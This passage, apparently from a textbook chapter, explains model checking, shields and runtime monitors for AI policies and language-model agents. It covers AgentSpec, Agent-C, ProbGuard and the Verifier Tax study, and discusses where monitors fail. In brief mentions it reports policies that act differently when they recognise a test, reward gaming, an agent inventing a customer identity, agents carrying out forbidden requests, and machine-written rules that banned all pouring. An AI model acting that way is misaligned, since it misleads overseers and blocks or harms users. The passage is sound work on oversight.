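| falling into the water (Frozen Lake) | 0.18 | 0.96–0.98 for four, 0 for one |
| going bankrupt (stock market) | 0 | 0 for three, 0.15 for one, no result in five hours for one |

Mistral 7B got the only perfect safety score on Frozen Lake, but the score is misleading because the agent avoids the holes without ever reaching the goal. Its chain had four states and ten transitions, while the shortest route to the goal passes through seven states. A policy that always answers "up" would produce the same chain, with the agent sliding back and forth along the top row. As with the badge rule, this safety formula needs to be paired with one about success, here P(F goal).

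These models had at most a few billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Long running times are a problem for larger models too. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before each answer, took over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

### Asking for a policy instead of an action

In November 2026, Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had a language model write the policy itself, as the weights of a small neural network. This is possible because such networks can express rules exactly. Let relu(z) be the larger of z and 0. For a whole number f, such as a fuel level, and a threshold c,

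relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise. Another neuron can combine several such conditions with *and*, so a language model can decide on a rule in words and then translate it into numbers. Storm checks the finished network, and if it breaks the requirement, the language model gets the computed probability and some of the network's choices and edits the weights.

Gross ran two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, three times each on three tasks. All 18 resulting networks reached the highest probability of success possible for any policy before the language models received any feedback from Storm. Of the six networks written for a taxi with two jobs, four also completed a third job with probability 1, and two completed it with probability 0. Checking the two-job formula could not reveal this failure.

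A harder requirement was that, until both jobs were done, the taxi must never carry a passenger while it had fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network satisfied this with probability 1, but it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions. This raised its accuracy to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored the probability to 1. Accuracy counts all states equally, including those the taxi never visits, but a single wrong choice on its usual route can break the rule every time.

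Anyone can repeat the check because the network the language model has written stays fixed, even though the language model's answers vary from run to run. The robot can also run the small network without consulting the language model again. This has worked only on environment models with up to 16,496 states and networks with at most two layers of 32 neurons.

### Sampled actions

Many policies choose at random, picking action a in state s with probability π(a|s). The chain then averages over the actions:

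P(s → s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) × P(s, a, s′).

Suppose the vaccine robot uses its card reader's fast mode for 30% of scans and the slow mode for the rest. The chance of a wrong acceptance per scan is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0095, and the chance of a blank reading is 0.0555. The risk per visit is therefore 0.0095/(1 − 0.0555) ≈ 0.0101. A checker that followed only the more likely action would assume the slow mode every time and report a risk of 0.0052, about half the actual figure.

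Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, checked a policy for a version of the video game Crazy Climber, in which the player has to avoid falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action and 1 when it sampled its actions, probably because a small chance of a slip at every step adds up to certainty over a long game. Including all the actions made the Markov chain five times larger and increased the checking time from two and a half minutes to 22.

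Even with a fixed seed, a language model may give different answers to the same input. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Reproducibility* that rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that this order depends on what else the chip is processing. They found that the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) varies noticeably between runs when it lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it is close to 0 or 1. A policy that gives two actions similar probabilities is therefore the most likely to act differently on the ward than it did during the check.

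Software can remove this variation, but it slows inference by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The software doesn't help if the provider changes the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may silently put a new version behind the same name, and the hospital would then be running a policy that nobody has checked.

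### Memory and long contexts

COOL-MC queries the policy once per state, so it assumes the policy has no memory. Suppose the robot scans in fast mode first and switches to slow mode after a blank reading. The MDP has a single *scanning* state, for which the checker records "fast" and computes a risk of 0.0217. The true risk is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.0052 ≈ 0.0204. To compute the true risk, the engineer has to add the proposition "has had a blank reading" to the state.

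This remedy works for any finite memory, but it multiplies the number of states by the number of states the memory can be in. An agent that rereads its whole transcript before each action has a different memory state for each possible transcript, and with ten possible observations per step, there are 10²⁰ possible transcripts after 20 steps. Volk and colleagues warn that a variable without a size limit, such as a list, can make the state space infinite, and a growing transcript is such a list.

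Writing a new prompt at each step from the current state alone avoids the problem, as in the Frozen Lake study. The result then applies on the ward only if the robot is prompted the same way there, without its chat history.

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) introduced another approach for *recurrent* neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step. It extracts a controller with finitely many memory states from the trained network and model-checks that controller. The original network may behave differently, so it is safest to run the extracted controller. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that no method of this kind always succeeds, because the general problem with partial observations is undecidable.

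### Checking the text a model writes

The output of a language model is a Markov chain if each state is the text so far. Its size is a problem because every step has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, therefore keep only the most likely tokens. They add tokens from most to least likely until the total probability reaches a threshold α or they have k tokens, and send all other tokens to a dead-end state. If the four possible tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and α is 0.8, they keep the first two, and the dead-end state gets the remaining 0.15.

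Storm's result is exact for the shortened chain, but the hospital needs the probability for the language model itself. Let q be the computed probability that unwanted text appears, and r the probability of reaching the dead end before it does. Any of the discarded continuations might contain unwanted text, so the true probability lies between q and q + r. Showing that the model meets a safety rule therefore requires q + r to be small, but the study reports only q.

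The difference can be large. With α = 0.8 and five tokens, r can be as high as 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or higher if the limit of k tokens applies first. After the words "The player won because", the computed probability that Gemma-2B would continue with text leaning towards men was 0.002, so the guaranteed range is roughly 0.002 to 0.67. The real error is probably much smaller. In a test with two tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 changed the result only from 0.004 to 0.005, although this result from one prompt does not establish a bound.

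To keep r below 0.01, α must be about 0.998 for five tokens and 0.9999 for a hundred. Even at α = 0.8, the five-token chain for Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states, so a bound this tight for a whole paragraph seems infeasible.

### Neural networks in continuous control

When a neural network steers a system with continuous quantities, a reachability tool has to enclose the network's outputs at every step before it can enclose the next states. Suppose a network with two neurons sets the power of the drawer's cooler to

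u = relu(T − 4) − relu(T − 4.5),

and the temperature T is between 4 and 5 °C. The power rises with the temperature and levels off at 0.5.

| Method | Range computed for u |
|---|---|
| exact | 0 to 0.5 |
| a separate interval for each neuron | −0.5 to 1 |
| zonotope | 0 to 0.75 |
| zonotopes, with T split at 4.5 °C | 0 to 0.5 |

The interval method combines the highest output of one neuron with the lowest output of the other, although both read the same temperature. A *zonotope* is a shape that preserves such links by storing each output as a linear function of the inputs plus a bounded error. Splitting the input range at 4.5 °C removes the error here, because the network is exactly linear on each side. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the tool CORA combines zonotopes with splitting.

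That competition covers *open-loop* questions, such as whether a network still classifies an image correctly when the image is noisy. In a *closed loop*, the network's output changes the next state, which is then its next input, so any overestimate in one step enlarges every later enclosure. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested its tool CLIPPER on the 2025 closed-loop competition suite, which has 12 problems about nine systems. CLIPPER solved two of the largest problems that CORA didn't, an aeroplane with 12 state variables and an attitude-control problem with 6. By comparison, a robot that steers by camera has thousands of input values at each step. The test replaced the differential equations with an approximation in discrete time steps, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

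### Sampling when nobody can list the states

Often the only model is a simulator too detailed to enumerate. *Statistical model checking* runs the policy in it many times, evaluates the formula on each trace and counts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured fraction is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, after

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. An error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, however large or small the system is. Halving the error takes four times as many.

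If no run fails, a different calculation gives a tighter bound. If a policy fails with probability p on each run, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% if p is above 0.00994. So 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

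The runs have to end, so *always* and *eventually* need time limits. More importantly, both calculations assume that the runs come from the same distribution as real use. Three hundred simulated visits by honest nurses don't show how the policy would respond to a thief with a stolen card, and a policy that can recognise a test may act differently in it.

A compromise is to learn a Markov chain from recorded runs and model-check it. A survey by Dantas and colleagues describes two systems that do something similar for language-model agents. ProbGuard learns a chain with statistical error bounds, and AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process while the agent is working. The survey included no study that used PCTL model checking, as in PRISM, on the plans of such agents.

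### Why training on the formula doesn't replace the check

A policy still needs to be checked even if it has been trained to earn a high reward derived from the formula, and two theoretical results from 2022 show why. Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that certain kinds of translation from LTL into rewards cannot be done without knowing the transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a learner can guarantee, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance only for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps.

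Suppose, for example, that the robot must choose one of two card readers and use it forever, under the rule G ¬wrong. One reader never makes a mistake, and the other accepts a wrong card once in a billion scans. The rule holds with probability 1 for the first and 0 for the second, since the rare mistake is certain to happen over an endless run. But after a million training scans of each, the robot has almost certainly seen no mistake from either and can only guess which is better. However many training scans the hospital allows, some error rates are too small for the robot to detect reliably. If the rule covers only the next thousand scans, the difficulty disappears, because the worse reader then has only about a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule.

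A more practical problem is that most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, giving them less weight. With the common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full value, so training may produce a policy that saves a second now even though it is certain to violate a requirement later.

Training on a formula may well produce a good policy despite these results. The proof by Yang, Littman and Carbin concerns the worst case, and a learner given a lower limit on every non-zero probability can do better. But Manganaris and colleagues point out that rewards give no guarantees, partly because a policy can score well in ways the designers did not intend. Where a model is available, building the induced chain and checking it shows whether the policy meets the requirement.

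### The case for guarantees from a world model

All the checks in this section need a model of the environment or a source of realistic runs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to base the safety of advanced AI on such a model. Their approach has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can audit. The argument can be set out in five premises:

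1. Tests cannot rule out rare disasters in situations that the tests left out.
2. People, with help from AI, can build a world model that covers the relevant effects and represents its own uncertainty.
3. They can state in terms of that model which effects are unacceptable.
4. A verifier can prove that the system's actions keep the probability of those effects below a limit.
5. The real world stays within what the model allows.

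If all five premises are true, the probability of the specified harms is below the limit. The arithmetic of clean runs supports the first premise. The third involves all the difficulties of writing formulas and labels, which are worse for a label like "harm to humanity" than for "drawer open". For the fourth, the verifier can check each plan or small policy that a trillion-parameter network proposes, as Storm does in weight-space programming, instead of checking the network itself, which looks hopeless.

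Most of the disagreement is about the second and fifth premises. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about the physical world needs both a detailed model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and that neither is available for the threats people worry about most. For example, no one can calculate what an arbitrary new DNA sequence would do in a human body, so no one can prove that a machine that makes DNA will never produce a dangerous one.

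One reply from supporters is that a world model can be imprecise where knowledge is poor. An interval MDP, for example, gives transition probabilities as ranges. But these ranges don't cover outcomes missing from the model, and if the modellers broaden the model until they are sure it includes every possible outcome, the verifier may reject every useful action.

Another reply is to begin with narrow systems that engineers already model well, such as power grids. This seems to me the strongest part of the proposal.

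Checking a policy in a model of its environment requires only work that control engineers already do, but it helps little with a general-purpose assistant that millions of people use for unforeseen tasks.

AI may also make world models much easier to write. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, and by 2026 language models were writing useful formal models of software. So far this progress supports the fourth premise more than the second. An engineer can check a formal model of a program against the program's code, but there is no code for checking a model of a hospital ward, and an AI system that writes one can leave out the same things a person would.

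The remaining reply, which concerns the fifth premise, is that the system can compare the world with the model while it runs, as ModelPlex does, and switch to a safe fallback when the two differ. The vaccine robot's fallback is to shut the drawer and stop. But an AI system that adjusts drug doses in intensive care may have no safe fallback, and some harms become visible only long after the action that caused them.

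## Checking actions as they are taken

A hospital without a usable model of its ward can still check the robot's actions while it works. A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether a formula holds. It checks only the states the robot reaches, so it works for policies and environments far too large for model checking. But at any point it has read only the beginning of the trace, and whether the formula holds may depend on the rest.

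### Three verdicts

In 2006 Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart gave LTL a semantics for this situation. After any finite beginning of a trace, the monitor reports one of three verdicts:

- *satisfied*, if every continuation satisfies the formula;
- *violated*, if no continuation does;
- *undecided*, if some do and others don't.

For the badge rule, ¬open W badged, the verdicts match the states of the automaton.

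| | Plan A | Plan B | Nobody comes, and the robot drives home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| After step 1 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| After step 2 | satisfied | violated | undecided |
| Later | satisfied | violated | undecided |

The last column differs from LTLf, which accepts the trace because it has ended. The monitor's verdicts allow for further events. They would be the same for the stricter rule ¬open U badged, since a nurse could always badge in later.

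Some formulas never get a verdict. For example, G(open → F ¬open) requires that whenever the drawer is open, it eventually shuts. A drawer that has been open for a year may still shut, and one that is shut now may later open and stay open forever, so the monitor reports *undecided* after every finite trace. Adding a deadline for shutting the drawer solves the problem.

A formula is *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would lead to a verdict. This definition may be stricter than an engineer wants. For example, (¬open W badged) ∧ G F docked is not monitorable, because once a nurse has badged in, only G F docked remains, and no finite trace can settle whether it holds. A monitor for the whole formula would still detect that Plan B violates the first half.

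### When a violation is already on its way

The monitor reports Plan B's violation only after the drawer is open. To prevent the violation, it has to check each action before the robot takes it, which requires predicting the labels that will follow. Predicting one step ahead is enough for the badge rule, because the drawer stays shut until the robot opens it.

Checking other rules requires looking ahead. Suppose a badge now expires after six time steps, and the drawer must never be open without a valid badge. Once the robot opens the drawer, the drawer stays open for two or three steps, depending on how quickly the nurse takes the vaccines.

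| Steps left on the badge when the robot decides to open | Steps left while the drawer is open | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3, 2 and perhaps 1 | always in time |
| 3 | 2, 1 and perhaps 0 | a violation if the nurse is slow |
| 2 | 1, 0 | a violation whatever anyone does |
| 1 | 0 | an immediate violation |

A monitor that predicts one step ahead blocks only the action in the last row. It allows the drawer to be opened with two steps left because this breaks no rule immediately, even though a violation is then unavoidable.

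### How to compute a shield

A *shield* is a component that removes or replaces actions from which the agent could no longer guarantee a safety property. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute it by solving a game between the agent and its environment. In outline:

1. Pair every state of the rule's automaton with every state of a model of the environment.
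2. Discard the pairs in which the rule is violated.
3. Discard every pair in which each available action might lead to a discarded pair.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes.

The remaining pairs form the *winning region*. From any pair in this region, the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the region.

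For the expiring badge, step 2 discards every state in which the drawer is open with no steps left. The first round of step 3 discards the states with one step left in which the drawer has just opened or is in its second open step. The second round discards the state with two steps left in which the drawer has just opened, and later rounds would discard nothing more. The shield therefore lets the robot open the drawer only when at least four steps are left.

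Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank as their example. The level must stay below 100 litres, up to 2 litres can flow in per second, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres another 6 could flow in before the valve may close again, bringing the level to 100. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

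A shield can act before the policy, by giving it a list of allowed actions, or after it, by replacing unsafe choices. The second arrangement works even with an already trained policy that has no information about the shield. The policy can be a neural network of any size, because computing the shield requires only the rule and the environment model. The shield has to stay in place after training, since a policy trained with a shield that corrects its choices may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself.

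Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks no more than it must, given what its model of the environment permits. If the model allows the nurse to keep her hand in the drawer for any length of time, the algorithm discards every state with an open drawer, and the robot can never deliver anything. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the guarantee no longer holds, and the shield as they construct it then allows every action. On a ward, it would be wiser to stop the robot and call someone.

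In their experiments, which included grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. In one grid world, however, the learner found the best route only when it could give the shield three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrected ones. The problems were small and the grid worlds had exact models, so the results are weak evidence of how a shield would affect a robot's performance on a busy ward.

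### Shields for unavoidable risks

Step 3 treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as a likely one. The robot's card reader can make a mistake on any scan, so an ordinary shield for "never accept a wrong card" would forbid all scanning. In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed *probabilistic shields*, which compute how likely a violation is after each action and block the actions that are too risky.

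A natural way to do this is to assume that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action. If the robot scans once in fast mode and uses slow mode for further scans, its risk is about 0.0204. With a limit of 0.021, the shield allows the fast scan. But it makes the same calculation before the next scan and allows fast mode again. A robot that uses fast mode every time has a risk of 0.0217, which is over the limit, even though the shield approved every decision. To limit the risk of a whole visit, the shield has to track the risk the robot has already taken.

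### Monitors for language-model agents

Several systems check the actions of language-model agents as they occur. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The badge rule could look like this:

```
rule @badge_before_opening
trigger open_drawer
check !nurse_has_badged_in
enforce stop
end
```

Instead of stopping, the system can ask the user, take a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. The conditions are ordinary Python functions, so a rule about the past is only as reliable as the function that searches the history. Checking the conditions takes a few milliseconds.

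With hand-written rules, a simulated household agent completed none of its hazardous tasks, down from up to 79% in some categories. Its success on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write rules. These caught 87% of risky programs in a test with a coding agent, but one of its household rules, meant to prevent harmful spills, banned all pouring, even to water plants.

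*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can state directly that one tool call must come before or after another. The rules can also compare the calls' arguments and results. For example, a rule can let the agent look up an order only after identifying a customer who owns it. Before each call, a logic solver checks whether the trace so far, with the new call added, has any continuation that satisfies the rules. If it has none, the call would make the verdict *violated* in three-valued monitoring, so Agent-C blocks it and has the language model generate a different call.

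Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| | No monitor | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
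| Qwen3-32B, shop | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Agents with Agent-C broke no rules, but as with Soteria, the evaluation used the rules that the monitor enforces. The rise in task completion, which was largest for the weaker model, is more informative. In 17 further shop scenarios, simulated customers asked for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of them without a monitor and in none with Agent-C. Agent-C made Qwen3-32B's ordinary tasks take 44% longer.

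Agent-C checks whether some continuation obeys the rules, whereas a shield checks whether the agent can guarantee one. A check like Agent-C's would let the robot open the drawer with three steps left on the badge, because the rules can still be obeyed if the nurse is quick. It would probably also let the robot open the drawer with two steps left, since the solver has the rules but no model of how long a drawer stays open.

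*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) addresses this gap with a model learned from recorded traces. In the paper's example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each recorded state to a few true-or-false facts, counts how often each combination follows another, and turns the counts into a Markov chain. At run time, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its present state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard warns the agent in its prompt or stops it.

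In tests with a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. The useful threshold varied, however. In one collision scenario, the warning came 0.34 seconds ahead when the threshold was a 30% chance of staying safe, and 23.9 seconds ahead when it was 70%. With a household agent, adding warnings to the prompt cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it completed without a monitor. Stopping the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings.

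ProbGuard's formal error bound applies only to chains learned from enough data, and the driving chains were learned from 30 traces per scenario, which is far too few. An event that happens on 1% of trips has a 74% chance of being absent from 30 traces. The chain also describes what the agent usually does rather than all the actions it could take. ProbGuard may therefore sound an alarm while a safe action is still available, which is useful, but it can't identify that action.

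### Blocked actions and finished tasks

A monitor that blocks the right actions may still leave the agent unable to finish its task safely. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. In some runs, a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action and could reject it up to three times. For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, this verifier blocked 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. (Elsewhere the paper describes the figure as a share of episodes.) Hardly any tasks ended both correctly and safely:

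| | Completed, no verifier | Of all tasks, safely | Completed, verifier with policy | Of all tasks, safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |

In a third version, the verifier did not have the written policy. Across all three versions, the rate of safe completion was below 5% in 11 of 12 settings.

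Most of the shop violations were invented identities. In one case, a customer declined to give any identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup worked, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. The verifier was instructed to approve every identity search, so it was unlikely to stop this. Sah and colleagues suggest that ordinary code should reject any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session. Like the badge rule, this is a rule about the past, and it can be enforced without a language model.

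The study is weak evidence that blocking itself causes tasks to fail, because safe completion was just as rare without a verifier and these models failed most tasks anyway. But it does show that a high blocking rate can occur with almost no safe completions, so an evaluation that reports only blocked actions leaves out the more important result, how often agents complete tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues found no replication of the study and gave its result their lowest certainty rating. On the same benchmark, agents with Agent-C completed between 35% and 80% of ordinary tasks within the rules. The two studies count violations differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that monitoring generally leads to safe completion rates below 5%.

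Agents often recover badly after a rejection. After a safety rejection, GPT-OSS-20B completed 32% of 25 airline tasks and none of three shop tasks. The verified designs also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

A monitor may intervene when the agent is halfway through a task. Suppose an airline agent cancels a passenger's old booking, and the monitor then correctly blocks the new one because the passenger's voucher can't pay for it. The passenger is left with no flight. Checking the complete plan before the agent acts could catch this problem. A shield that keeps the agent in states from which it can still both obey the rules and finish the task could also prevent it, but the shield requires a model of how the tools behave.

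There is little evidence so far that whole-plan checks help. In Soteria's airline tests, verifying the plan barely changed the success rate, while adding the monitor raised it considerably. A plan check also can't catch a customer number invented during execution.

Dantas and colleagues call for agents that can replan safely after an action is blocked. The monitor already holds part of what a planner needs, because its automaton state records what the rest of the trace must satisfy. One way to replan would be Weld and Etzioni's evasion, which turns a missing condition into a subgoal. For example, if a badge has too few steps left, the robot should ask the nurse to badge in again.
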